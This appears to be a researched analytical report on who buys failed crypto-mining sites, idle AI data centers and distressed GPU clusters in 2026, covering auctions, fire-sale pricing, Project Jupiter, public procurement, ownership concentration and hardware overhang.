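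Core Scientific's recovery depends on the AI boom. Its long-term debt rose from $1.06 billion to $4.30 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly all its revenue comes from CoreWeave, which is under financial strain. CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific in 2025, but its shareholders voted against the deal. The next 530 megawatts will make Core Scientific less dependent on CoreWeave, but that program involves another neocloud with credit support from the chipmaker AMD, according to NewsBreak's *Core Scientific Q3 Colocation Revenue Reaches $215.4 Million*. If both tenants failed, the sites could go through bankruptcy a second time.

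### What the buyers wanted

Compute North, which housed machines for other miners, filed for bankruptcy in September 2022 and never recovered. It owed more than $400 million and settled $250 million of that by selling most of its assets, according to CoinGeek. CoinGeek also reports that Compute North's stake in a 280-megawatt wind-powered site in Texas went to Generate Capital, one of the company's largest lenders. U.S. Bitcoin Corp, a miner, ran the site for Generate and later merged with Hut 8, another miner. The rush for AI sites had barely begun, so a stronger miner was still the natural operator for a failed mining site.

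Landlords can also end up with the assets. In December 2025 a court approved a $185 million deal between the bankrupt miner Rhodium and Whinstone, which owned its site and supplied its power. Whinstone got nearly everything Rhodium owned, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Bitcoin Miner Rhodium Approved to Wind Down Operations* (2025).

Owners of mining machines who had no site for them did much worse. Core Scientific ended its contract with a smaller company, NFN8, in mid-2023. ServerNews reports that NFN8 was left with thousands of working machines it couldn't immediately install elsewhere, and that it stopped paying the investors who had leased it the machines. NFN8 later filed for bankruptcy, mainly because of a fire at another site.

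By 2026, buyers were paying for mining sites without taking over the mining businesses. Core Scientific bought land beside its campus in Muskogee, Oklahoma, in August for $444.3 million. Nordqvist (2026), in *Core Scientific pays $444 million for 440MW Oklahoma power position*, reports that the purchase included about 40 acres, a substation and agreements for 440 megawatts of electricity. The seller kept its mining business, staff and customer contracts, and can stay on parts of the land until mid-2028 while it winds down. Core Scientific promised another $40 million if 40 more megawatts became available by the end of the year. A few months earlier, Core Scientific had written off $266.5 million of its own mining equipment and infrastructure.

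In late November, Hut 8 agreed to pay American Bitcoin, a miner whose founders include Eric Trump and Donald Trump Jr., up to $460.7 million to remove its working machines from four sites. Coin Insider's *American Bitcoin Agrees to Up to $460.7 Million Buyout With Hut 8* reports that American Bitcoin keeps the machines and must normally move them within 45 days of receiving notice, at its own expense. The first notice covers about 200 megawatts and $243.4 million.

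Hut 8 had just signed a lease with what it called "a developer of frontier AI models" for a site with the same power capacity, according to Protos' *Hut 8 serves 'removal notice' to Trump-linked American Bitcoin*. Bloomberg's *Trump family-backed American Bitcoin to receive up to $460 million* puts the lease at $7.2 billion. The payment of up to $460 million may not be a fair market price, because Hut 8 controls about 80% of the votes in American Bitcoin and the companies share executives.

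Electricity is worth so much to an AI company because its computing hardware loses value even without power. At Epoch's average, the hardware for one megawatt costs $30 million, so if it lasts five years, it loses roughly $500,000 of value a month. Core Scientific expects to turn 1.5 gigawatts of grid and on-site power at Muskogee into about 1 gigawatt for customers' computers, so each usable megawatt in the August purchase cost about $1.5 million. A company with chips ready to install would recover that cost by starting about three months earlier, and new grid connections in the US often take years.

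### The Poolin auction

Poolin once ran the world's largest mining pool, a service that combines miners' computing power and divides the coins among them. After China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, Poolin built two sites in West Texas, Pyote and Tarbush. The Energy Mag's *Poolin Files Chapter 11, Lines Up $52M Sale* (2026) reports that the sites at first received only 100 megawatts of power, although early talks with the local utility had suggested as much as 600. Poolin had ordered machines for 600 megawatts and lost about $8.8 million selling equipment. The Texas companies lost $45.9 million in total.

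Poolin stopped mining at the sites on July 10, 2026, and filed for bankruptcy on July 22. It had already contacted more than 335 potential buyers, mainly AI and other computing companies, property funds and miners. Seven made written offers. A company called Thor CALAP agreed to open bidding in the court-supervised sale at $52 million, with $37 million for Tarbush and $15 million for Pyote. That was close to the $49 million price of a sale that was announced in December 2023 but never completed.

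Hut 8 won the September auction with a $140 million offer of cash and other consideration, The Block reported. The backup bids were also far above Thor's. The miner DigiPower X offered $36.5 million for Pyote, and Pecos Industrial Development, acting for the AI infrastructure company Fluidstack, offered $100.5 million for Tarbush.

After other parties objected to the $140 million sale, Hut 8 and Poolin signed new contracts. The judge gave rivals until October 1 to make another offer, but nobody did, and he approved the sale the next day. Under the new contracts, Hut 8 pays $100 million when the sale closes, according to Bondoro's summary of the court documents, *Poolin Technology PTE. Ltd*. It pays up to $80 million more if it leases the sites as non-crypto-mining data centers or sells them to someone who will build one.

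The guaranteed payment is therefore a little under twice the opening bid, and the maximum is about three and a half times. If Hut 8 never finds an AI tenant, Poolin's creditors could end up with less than $137 million, the total of the two backup bids. Those bids may also have had conditions, though.

The Tarbush contract shows most clearly that Hut 8 was buying access to power. Poolin's lease on the land had ended, so Hut 8 couldn't take it over. Hut 8 is getting the substation, other equipment and the right to draw 176 megawatts, which it plans to use on neighboring land. The extra payment for Tarbush is due even if the data center is on another property, as long as it uses those power rights.

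The table compares the price per megawatt of grid power in the 2026 deals.

| Deal | Price | Grid power | Price per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poolin, opening bid | $52 million | 230 MW | $0.23 million |
| Poolin, paid at closing | $100 million | 230 MW | $0.43 million |
| Poolin, with AI tenants at both sites | $180 million | 230 MW | $0.78 million |
| Muskogee | $444 million | 440 MW | $1.01 million |
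| Moving American Bitcoin out | $243 million | About 200 MW | $1.22 million |

American Bitcoin will receive most of the $243 million over three years. At the 15% discount rate that its contract sets for early payment, the full amount is worth roughly $200 million today, close to Muskogee's price. The Poolin sites are cheaper partly because their power still depends on approvals. Hut 8 (2026) describes 230 megawatts as the most the sites could draw once the infrastructure is complete. Hut 8 can cancel the purchase if the grid operator and the utility don't confirm the promised power. The sale is due to close on December 15, 2026, but Poolin can delay it until March 2027.

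### Why the bids rose, and who would be missing in a bust

Thor's opening bid was low even though the company was interested in AI and also wanted a neighboring property for an AI data center (Zigterman, 2026). Thor had negotiated its price before facing any rivals at auction, and a bidder who expects to find an AI tenant can afford to pay far more than $52 million.

Hut 8's most recent lease at Beacon Point, another of its Texas campuses, gives an idea of how much more. Hut 8 expects 500 megawatts of grid power there to support 352 megawatts of customers' equipment and to earn about $655 million a year after operating costs, or $1.86 million per usable megawatt. If the Poolin sites did equally well, their 230 megawatts would support about 160 and earn around $300 million a year. Hut 8 would first have to spend about $2.2 billion on buildings, cooling and electrical equipment at Epoch's average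 cost. The $128 million gap between $52 million and $180 million is about 6% of that, so a bidder with a tenant would be unwise to lose the auction over it.

Without a tenant, the $300 million a year disappears and the sites are worth what a miner would pay for them. Mining there lost money. At least three of the four named bidders wanted the sites for AI. In 2022 the miners' customers and lenders were in trouble, but AI demand was about to surge. In a general AI bust, Hut 8 and Fluidstack would be short of customers at the same time as the company whose sites were for sale.

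Hut 8 might even be a seller. It has 1,330 megawatts under construction for AI tenants, with the first halls due in the second quarter of 2027. It held about $6.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but can't spend all of it freely. If its tenants failed, it would probably spend what it could on finishing those halls and finding new tenants for them before bidding for more land in West Texas.

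In a bust, similar sites might therefore sell for around the original $52 million or less. They would still have some value because a factory could use the grid connection, though few manufacturers want 176 megawatts in a remote part of Texas.

### China's empty data centers

China's glut is a better guide than the mining bust to what happens when expected demand doesn't arrive. The Chinese centers already had AI chips, and no other industry was waiting to take over the sites.

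Local governments, state-backed companies and property investors launched more than 500 AI data-center projects in 2023 and 2024, and more than 150 were operating by early 2025, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. That count comes from Caiwei Chen's March 2025 investigation for MIT Technology Review. Chen also cited Chinese news reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025).

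The 80% figure is an upper limit and covers only new capacity, some of which had opened too recently to have many customers. But the government was worried too. Its planning agency set a goal of having at least 60% of the country's data centers online by the end of the year, according to the Chinese online magazine Sixth Tone.

Owners struggled to rent out or sell their chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* describes a collapse in the GPU rental market and data centers that were out of date before they were fully running. At the peak, an H100, which US export controls barred from sale to China, had cost as much as 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on the black market. By early 2025, some projects were selling their surplus GPUs. "Everyone seems to be selling, but there aren't many buyers," one person in the trade told MIT Technology Review (quoted in TechSpot).

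### Why the Chinese centers stayed empty

Many owners had planned to rent GPUs to companies that wanted to train their own models. Then the Chinese lab DeepSeek released strong models that anyone could download, including its best-known one in January 2025. Companies that could adapt these models had much less reason to train their own. They still needed computing power to run the models, but often in a different location and on a cluster arranged differently.

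Builders had put many centers in remote regions, where electricity was cheap. EMARKETER says these were too far from the main AI hubs for inference that needs quick responses. Distance probably explains only part of the problem, because a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber and back, while a chatbot usually takes seconds to finish an answer. The delay matters more for uses such as live speech or video, and a slow or crowded network can make it much longer.

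Mixing types of chips also makes training harder. In a large training run, all the chips usually have to finish one step before any can start the next, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole run. Many Chinese operators combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones such as Huawei's, which also need different software. Mixed chips are much less of a problem for inference, as Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 showed. But someone still has to adapt and maintain the software for each type of chip, and a property investor may not have staff who can do that.

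Slow links between servers also hurt training more than inference. Suppose servers training a model with 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) have to exchange updates to all of them. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. A server with eight 400-gigabit network cards can send that in half a second, but a single 10-gigabit connection takes 160 seconds. If the calculations for each step take ten seconds, the chips on the slow connection spend most of their time waiting.

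### A national pool

In July 2025 Reuters reported a Chinese government plan to connect surplus data centers in a state-run network that would sell their computing power. Such a network could help customers find idle machines. It would work best for jobs that split into independent pieces, such as processing a large collection of documents overnight.

A pool can't easily turn a hundred small centers into one big one. A training run sharing a 10-gigabit line between two cities would face the same 160-second wait as in the example. Training methods that exchange updates less often can reduce the delay, but they don't make the chips newer or more alike. A pool can also sell only what customers want, so centers with outdated chips might stay empty even if everyone could find them.

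It is unclear how many of the idle centers were in use by late 2026, or how much the pool had sold. Demand for AI computing grew worldwide that year, so some centers have probably filled. But the Chinese buyers in SMM's market reports wanted matched H200 servers with fast networking and a warranty, which many of the hastily built centers may not be able to offer.

### Who gained from each glut

| | US mining sites | China's idle AI centers |
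|---|---|---|
| What found a new use | Power connections, substations and land | Some GPUs, through resale |
| Who got it | Lenders and other miners at first, later AI landlords and their tenants | Mostly unknown buyers; the state planned to pool the rest |
| How long it took | About four years for Core Scientific | Unclear; many centers were empty in early 2025 |
| Gain for small users | Little | Cheaper GPU rental, if the hardware suited them |

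Electricity explains much of the difference. Rui Ma, who founded the media company Tech Buzz China and toured the country's AI industry, told Fortune (2025) that people there treat power for data centers as a "solved problem." An AI company in China could therefore build a new center in a better place, and had little reason to buy an idle one for its grid connection. In Texas, several bidders wanted almost nothing except the connection.

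The American sites also passed from one large user to another. A frontier AI developer is leasing the 200-megawatt site, probably all of it judging by Hut 8's lease, and Core Scientific rents nearly all its space to CoreWeave. Small miners such as NFN8 lost their space. Small companies can benefit indirectly, by renting GPUs from a neocloud or paying for access to a lab's models, but none of them got cheap hardware from a miner's failure.

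In China, smaller customers could rent at the lower prices from the start, but so many machines stayed idle that price can't have been the only obstacle. A university that wanted 64 matching GPUs with fast links between them could have rented them for less in 2025 than a year earlier, if one of the empty centers had them.

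## Who could buy the chips and the unfinished sites?

The best buyer for a failed company's equipment is usually a competitor, which already knows how to run it and has customers for it. But whatever bankrupted the company has often hurt its competitors too. In *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argue that specialized assets therefore sell for less when a whole industry is in trouble. The assets go either to the few competitors that still have cash or to outsiders, who can't use them as well and so pay less.

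The $1 billion cluster from the earlier example earns $165 million a year after running costs. A competitor that wants a 12% return would pay about $500 million for four years of that income. If no competitor has the money and the best bidder is an investment fund, the fund would offer about $455 million, because it has to pay an operator $15 million a year. If it also demands a 25% return because few others are bidding, it would offer only $354 million.

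The cluster earns the same rent whoever buys it, so the missing $147 million is a fire-sale loss. The fall in rents caused a separate, larger loss that no number of rich bidders could reverse. At the old rent, the same four years would have been worth about $820 million.

### What closed factories and used aircraft sold for

Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro (2001), in *Displaced Capital*, followed the equipment of aerospace plants that closed in the 1990s. After they allowed for its age, it sold on average for about 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. More specialized equipment sold at a bigger discount. Other aerospace companies bought an unusually large share of the equipment, and closing the plants and selling everything took several years.

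In *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998), Todd Pulvino compared the prices airlines got for used aircraft. Airlines with little room to borrow sold their aircraft for about 14% less than the average market price when the industry was depressed, but not when it was booming. In downturns, they were also more likely to sell to buyers outside the industry. Airlines with money bought more aircraft when prices were low.

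The aerospace discount mostly reflects how much value specialized machinery loses when its industry shrinks. Pulvino's 14% is closer to the discount that desperate sellers accept, because he compared similar aircraft sold by airlines in different financial health. Accelerators are more like aircraft than factory machinery, since they come in a few standard models and many companies can use them. But an H100 left idle for a year loses much more of its value than a parked aircraft does, so 14% is probably a low estimate for desperate sellers of chips. That discount comes on top of any fall in rents.

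### Who has the money, the power and the staff

| Buyer | Money | Power | Staff | What it would want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Plenty | Short of it | Yes | Powered sites |
| AI developers | Depends on investors | Mostly rented | Yes | Large matched clusters |
| Chipmakers | Plenty, at Nvidia | Little | Some | Customers for new chips |
| Lenders | Already in the deal | Comes with the site | No | Their money back |
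| Infrastructure and sovereign funds | Plenty | Comes with the site | Hired | Long leases |
| Governments and universities | Limited and slow | Limited | Few | Computing for research |
| Small cloud firms | Little | Limited | Yes | Cheap chips |

Hyperscalers could afford almost anything for sale in a bust, but many don't need more chips. Amazon is storing billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in warehouses, partly because it lacks the power to run them, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*. A company in that position would pay a good price for a failed neocloud's data centers that already have power, and might take the old chips only if they came with the building.

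Microsoft seems to be moving the same way. In November it was cutting the number of neoclouds it rents from but had not decided which to drop, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Microsoft* (2026). It had also let a contract for AI computing rented from Oracle run out. The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity* reports that Oracle's machines used an older generation of Nvidia chips and had become less useful to Microsoft.

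Microsoft still rents data centers on a large scale. It took on more than $200 billion of new data-center lease commitments in the past year, some of them for neocloud capacity, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *微軟砸數百億美元捧紅新雲端 如今退出部分建案 轉向擴建自家資料中心*. But its executives have grown wary of neoclouds that deliver late and now prefer to expand Microsoft's own data centers. Microsoft could therefore help push a neocloud into default by leaving as a customer, and later bid for the building.

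AI developers have been filling some of the gap. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026). But these are promises to rent, and developers pay for much of their computing with investors' money, which the same bust would cut off.

SpaceX is better placed because it also sells launches and satellite internet. It raised $40 billion of debt for GPUs in October. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Extend Slide* reported that Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds but wrote that buying one would be "pointless." SpaceX competes with the neoclouds, so he had a reason to disparage them. Even if SpaceX won't buy a neocloud along with its debts, it could still buy the company's chips or substation in a bankruptcy sale.

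Nvidia has a different motive from the other buyers because large sales of cheap used chips would compete with its new ones, and a failed neocloud is a lost customer. It has preferred to support chip owners before they fail, investing $2 billion each in CoreWeave and Nebius and getting an option to invest up to $2.1 billion in the neocloud IREN. In October it was discussing investing hundreds of millions more in the Australian neocloud Firmus, which had just abandoned its stock-market listing, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia in talks to invest more in AI cloud firm Firmus*.

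Nvidia has more than $170 billion at risk on neoclouds through investments, backstops and guarantees, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. Investors expect that support to continue. When Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, 11 days after announcing his resignation, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN each rose by 20% or more in a day (Asianet Newsable, *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*). But Nvidia earns its money by selling chips, so in a bust its own income would fall just as more neoclouds needed help.

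Lenders can become owners without new cash by bidding the debt they are owed. Some may also have enough money to wait. According to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, direct-lending funds, a type of private credit fund, raised $129 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a record for that period, but their lending in the third quarter was 28% lower than a year earlier.

Insurers have less freedom. Feeley notes that US rules require a life insurer to hold about $1 million of capital against a $100 million bond rated A-, but about $9.5 million if the bond is rated single B. An insurer may therefore sell a downgraded bond even if it still expects to be repaid. The buyer might be a hedge fund that would be happy to take over the data center if the borrower defaults.

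Infrastructure funds and sovereign funds, which invest a government's money, can wait longer for a return than a chip lender can. They mostly want buildings with long leases. In October 2025 a group including BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Singapore's ST Telemedia made a similar purchase after the fiber bust and held it for eight years. These funds would probably bid for well-located sites and leave the chips to whoever leases the building.

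Small cloud firms, known as neoclouds, know best how to run used accelerators, but few have the money to buy them. One industry study counted 323 neoclouds, and executives expect only seven to ten to survive, according to Asianet Newsable, citing The Information. The neocloud Nscale sought a valuation of $30 billion in its stock-market listing, but some investors suggested $16–19 billion.

Nscale was also the buyer in the clearest neocloud takeover of 2026. In July it agreed to buy Anyscale, which makes software for spreading AI work across many machines, for about $1.65 billion, according to Bloomberg (Dina (2026), in *Nscale buys Anyscale for about $1.65bn to move up the AI stack*). Nscale was adding software to a growing business, not buying a failed rival's hardware. GlobalData predicts in IT-Online that stronger neoclouds will absorb weaker ones, but those takeovers had barely begun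 by December. They may be hard to pay for, because a neocloud healthy enough to buy a rival still has to finance the sites it has already promised to its customers.

### What an unfinished site is worth

A buyer of a half-built data center has to pay for the rest of it and wait for it to open. The most it should pay is roughly

(value when finished − remaining cost, with interest) ÷ (1 + required return)^years until opening.

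Suppose a 100-megawatt site would be worth $1.6 billion, excluding chips, once it is finished and leased. That is about right at the rent Hut 8 expects from its latest lease. The buyer wants a 12% annual return and pays the remaining costs one year before the site opens. The last column repeats the calculation with a finished value 30% lower.

| What is already there | Left to spend | Wait | Most a buyer should pay | If finished sites lose 30% |
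|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land only | $1.35 billion | 5 years | $50 million | Nothing |
| Land, permits and grid connection | $1 billion | 2 years | $383 million | Nothing |
| The same, with a building but no cooling | $400 million | 1 year | $1.03 billion | $600 million |
| Building and cooling, but no power yet | $50 million | 4 years | $981 million | $676 million |
| Everything except chips | Nothing | None | $1.6 billion | $1.12 billion |

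If finished sites lose 30% of their value, the site that lacks cooling loses 42% and the one without a building becomes worthless as a data center. Early-stage sites lose the largest share of their value in a bust because they need the most construction, which costs the same whether rents are high or low. Construction may get cheaper, which would reduce the losses, and a patient buyer might pay something for the chance that rents recover.

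The calculation also assumes that the permits will be granted. If the chance of that is only 50%, and the buyer can find out before spending anything on construction, the offer should be about half as much. Uncertainty about the completion date can be almost as bad. One hedge fund turned down a data-center deal because the tenant could leave if the project ran more than three months late, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Infobae, *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026). James Martin of the bank SMBC told Reuters that investors would still finance projects further from completion, but at a higher price.

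New rules could make some sites more valuable and others much less so. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause new large data centers on her first day in office, and legislators are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, also wants a pause. A pause would delay a developer with only land and an application by at least another year, while the owner of a finished, permitted site nearby would have fewer new competitors.

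Developers should buy chips last, since chips lose value while they sit without power. If a developer fails with chips already in a building that has no electricity, the lenders should probably sell the chips to someone who has power and the building to someone who can wait for it.

### Project Jupiter

The best-known site in trouble is Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus in southern New Mexico, where Oracle plans to provide computing for OpenAI. The developer belongs to Blue Owl, whose funds also own most of Hyperion. About 20 banks lent $18 billion for construction, according to The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount*.

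Buildings are under construction at Jupiter, but its main power supply has no permit. The campus is meant to draw about 2.45 gigawatts from its own fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity without burning it. The fuel cells need a state air-quality permit and a new gas pipeline. The data halls don't need the air permit, so work on them has continued (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*). Work on the power plant had not begun by mid-October (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*).

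The permit has been delayed several times. In August New Mexico's Supreme Court halted the process after an environmental group challenged it. The court rejected the challenge in mid-September, but the hearing officer had stepped aside after two groups accused him of bias, according to KRWG's *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026). In November the company building the power plant waived the November 23 deadline for a decision, because regulators might otherwise have refused the permit and forced it to start again. The state then scheduled a public hearing for early December.

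In late September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, a claim that events outside a company's control excuse it from part of a contract. Oracle wanted protection from paying rent if the planned 2028 opening slipped, but said it wasn't leaving the project, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. An economist interviewed in KRWG's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt* (2026) said Oracle was reserving the right not to pay until the site was finished. During a delay, there would then be no rent to repay the construction lenders.

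Shortly after the notice, HSBC sold about $300 million of the loan at about 85 cents on the dollar, receiving about $255 million and losing about $45 million. Banks that leave a construction loan early often have to sell at a discount, so fear of default may not explain the whole loss. HSBC took the loss rather than wait for repayment, though no one has reported that it was short of cash.

For comparison, bonds for Hyperion traded just under 92 cents on the dollar in mid-October, and those for Project Excalibur, a Microsoft-backed site, traded below 88, according to Mint's *AI spending vs returns*. Fixed-rate bonds also lose value when interest rates rise, while construction loans usually have floating rates, so a larger share of Jupiter's discount than of theirs probably reflects worries about the project itself.

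A price of 85 cents on the dollar is attractive to the buyer if the site gets finished, because full repayment after two years would earn about 8.5% a year on top of the interest. If the loan defaults, the buyer breaks even as long as the lenders recover 85 cents, and a fund that owns enough of the loan can influence who gets the campus. Buying a project's debt at a discount may be the cheapest way for an outsider to acquire an AI data center.

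Few companies could use all of Jupiter. Filling its 2.45 gigawatts would take more than $70 billion of computing hardware at Epoch's average cost. The lenders could in principle sell the site in pieces, because different parts of the loan are tied to different buildings. But the buildings depend on the same fuel cells and pipeline, so nobody would pay much for a single building until its power supply was settled.

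Oracle is trying to settle it. In October it proposed connecting the campus to the local utility, El Paso Electric, for late-stage construction, testing and emergency backup. By December 1 it had offered the county more in return, including electricity-bill credits of $55 million a year for three years and $25 million a year for the next 15 (KRWG's *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2026)). The county was due to vote on the connection on December 8. The limited connection would make the site easier to finish but wouldn't replace the fuel cells.

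### When one customer leaves and another arrives

Data-center space has found new tenants quickly so far. In early 2025 Microsoft abandoned projects in the US and Europe totaling about 2 gigawatts. Google took over some of the European leases and Meta took some of the freed capacity there, according to TD Cowen analysts quoted in Bank Automation News' *Microsoft abandons data center projects, TD Cowen says*. The analysts thought Microsoft had more capacity than it expected to need, but Google and Meta evidently expected more demand.

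In 2026 Microsoft decided against more than doubling its agreement with Nscale at a site in Texas. Some of the capacity went to Figure AI, a humanoid robot maker much smaller than Google or Meta. Microsoft also canceled a deal worth about $3 billion for Nscale's site in Loughton, England, after delays to the grid connection pushed supply into the 2030s (Mehraj, Reuters, *Microsoft tightens oversight of neocloud data center projects, Bloomberg News reports*). A new tenant in Texas could get computing power fairly soon, but one at Loughton would have to wait for the same grid connection.

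Orders for power equipment can change hands before the equipment is built. SoftBank had reserved more than 13 gigawatts of gas turbines for AI data centers, and in November it reported a $3.7 billion loss after canceling orders (Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*). It denied Musk's claim that it had defaulted. SoftBank had reserved nearly 50% more than it needed. The loss included about $2.9 billion in advance payments that it couldn't recover, out of $9.5 billion it had paid, according to Jolyen's *SoftBank Reports $3.7 Billion Loss From Excess AI Power Equipment Orders*.

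The turbines freed by SoftBank's loss could let other buyers finish their power plants sooner than they had expected. The turbine maker GE Vernova had 122 gigawatts of orders and reservations at the end of September and was taking bookings for 2031. Allyson Gordon of UBS thought plenty of customers would want the freed turbines, perhaps at higher prices, according to a note quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Could Be First Shoe To Drop* (2026).

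All these handovers took place while demand was strong. In a bust, Google and Meta might cancel leases in the same month as Microsoft, and buyers might drop out of the queue for turbines while fewer new ones join it.

### Should governments buy?

A bust would give governments a chance to get computing power for university researchers, who can rarely afford large clusters. Plans for public AI computing already exist, though they weren't designed for buying from bankrupt companies. In the US, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (National AI Research Resource Task Force, 2023) asked for $2.6 billion over six years to give researchers computing, data and support. A government could adapt such a plan to buy a bankrupt company's cluster, or to rent it from the new owner.

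Suppose it wants 10,000 H100s for four years. Running them in rented space at $0.50 an hour each would cost about $175 million. The table adds the purchase price and compares the total with the cost of renting the chips instead, assuming researchers use them around the clock.

| Way of getting 10,000 H100s | Four-year cost |
|---|---|
| Buy at the 2026 refurbished price of $30,750 | $483 million |
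| Buy in a bust at 40% of the new price | $337 million |
| Rent at November 2026's $3.19 an hour | $1.12 billion |
| Rent in a bust at $1.34 an hour | $470 million |

Buying in a bust would cost $133 million less than renting in one and take about 13% of the task force's budget, but it is riskier. The government would need spare chips, staff and about 14 megawatts of power. It would also be stuck with the H100s if something much better became cheap, whereas a rental contract would let it switch. If procurement took two years, as it often does for public purchases, much of the advantage of buying at bust prices would be gone before researchers could use the chips.

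The main objection is that public money would rescue the lenders. In the example, they are owed $753 million on a cluster worth $500 million. If the government paid $600 million, the extra $100 million would go to the lenders, and researchers would get nothing for it.

The government could help lenders even if it lost the auction. Suppose the two highest private bidders would pay up to $500 million and $400 million. Without the government, the winner has to offer only slightly more than $400 million. If the government bids up to $480 million, the winner has to pay slightly more than that, and the lenders gain about $80 million without any public spending. Lenders who expect such bids might take bigger risks in the next boom.

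On the other hand, a bid below what the cluster is worth in its best use isn't a subsidy. If fire-sale prices are low only because other buyers lack cash, a government that buys at those prices gets good value, and some gain for the lenders may be an acceptable side effect. The government would have to set a maximum price in advance and stick to it. Alternatively, it could wait for the private sale and rent from the new owner, which would avoid pushing up the auction price provided the bidders didn't know it planned to rent.

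A public purchase also adds little to the total amount of computing if the cluster is already fully used, because it takes machines away from commercial customers. That may be worthwhile for research, but the best clusters to buy are those that would otherwise be shut down, and a mild bust might not produce many of them.

### Will ownership become more concentrated?

Most forecasters expect a few strong companies to absorb the weak ones. Lovelock of Gartner told CNBC that almost every market his firm tracks in the AI race would probably shrink to a duopoly. Feeley expects sovereign investors and companies with good credit, including hyperscalers, to buy powered sites for a fraction of what they cost to build. The main counterargument is that AI developers and newer companies such as Figure AI are buying from more suppliers. Anthropic and Google have been buying more from neoclouds while Microsoft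 buys less.

The sales so far mostly support the forecasters. Google and Meta took over Microsoft's European space, and the Poolin sites went to Hut 8, already a large landlord. Small firms became tenants. But the number of companies that disappear is a poor measure of concentration, because most of the 323 neoclouds must be tiny.

The installed base gives a better idea of how concentrated ownership could become. Five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and owners that depend on debt held perhaps 10% to 20%. If the five bought everything those owners had, their share would rise to between 81% and 91%. If they bought only half, it would rise to between 76% and 81%. Oracle is one of the five and has credit problems, so some of its capacity could end up with the other four.

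How far the share rises depends on how deep the bust is. In a mild one, neoclouds fail while hyperscalers still want more power, so the hyperscalers act as Shleifer and Vishny's cash-rich competitors and buy most of what comes up for sale. In a severe one, the hyperscalers would have too much capacity, and more of the hardware would go to lenders, funds and perhaps governments, none of which now own much of it. There would be more owners, but most of the new ones would have to hire somebody to run the machines, and experienced operators might be just as scarce as before.

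## Would the idle capacity create a hardware overhang?

Whoever owns the chips after a bust will want to use them again when funding returns. Some researchers worry about a hardware overhang, a stock of unused hardware large enough for AI capability to jump quickly once an obstacle to using it disappears. The obstacle could be missing software, a ban or, in a bust, a shortage of money.

### What people mean by an overhang

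In the older sense of the term, a hardware overhang arises when the hardware for powerful AI is available before the software. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a scenario in which computing keeps getting cheaper while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove very hard to find. When somebody finds them, there is enough cheap hardware to run AIs in huge numbers, perhaps thousands of times faster than human minds. Muehlhauser had made the same argument earlier with Anna Salamon. *Hardware overhang*, a page by AI Impacts, which researches AI's future, also describes the case where the software comes while hardware is still expensive. The first powerful AI would then cost a lot to run and stay rare.

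More recently, people have used the term for hardware that accumulates while something holds AI development back. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, gives the example of a five-year worldwide ban on improving AI. Chips would get better during the ban, so once it ended, developers could train models with far more computing power than before. Capabilities might then rise rapidly to their old trend, and safety researchers would have less time to study the most advanced models.

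Economists use a similar phrase, "capital overhang", when companies have built more than the economy can use. This slows growth because the companies have little reason to order more. In a Federal Reserve note, Li (2026) describes how capital overhangs often followed major new technologies such as canals and railroads.

In the discussion *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, one reader of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* objected that a hardware overhang can happen only once and that AI had probably used it up already. The shortage of accelerators in 2026 supports that view, since AI companies were using nearly every chip they could get, but a bust could create a new surplus.

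### Why a bust is different from a ban

If governments banned the training of new models, companies would still buy chips to run their existing ones. Chipmakers would still have a reason to design better chips, and the hardware available for training could keep growing throughout the ban. Heninger still expects a ban to slow chip development somewhat, because AI is one of the main markets for GPUs. A bust would slow it more because it directly reduces chip orders.

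Owners would also have a strong incentive to rent out the chips they already had. In a bust, they could accept any job that paid more than a chip's running costs, which are a small fraction of late-2026 rents, whereas a ban would make some of those jobs illegal. Some chips would still be switched off, particularly old ones in expensive locations and ones in clusters that don't suit any customer. Many others would stay in use for work that nobody would have paid for at the old prices.

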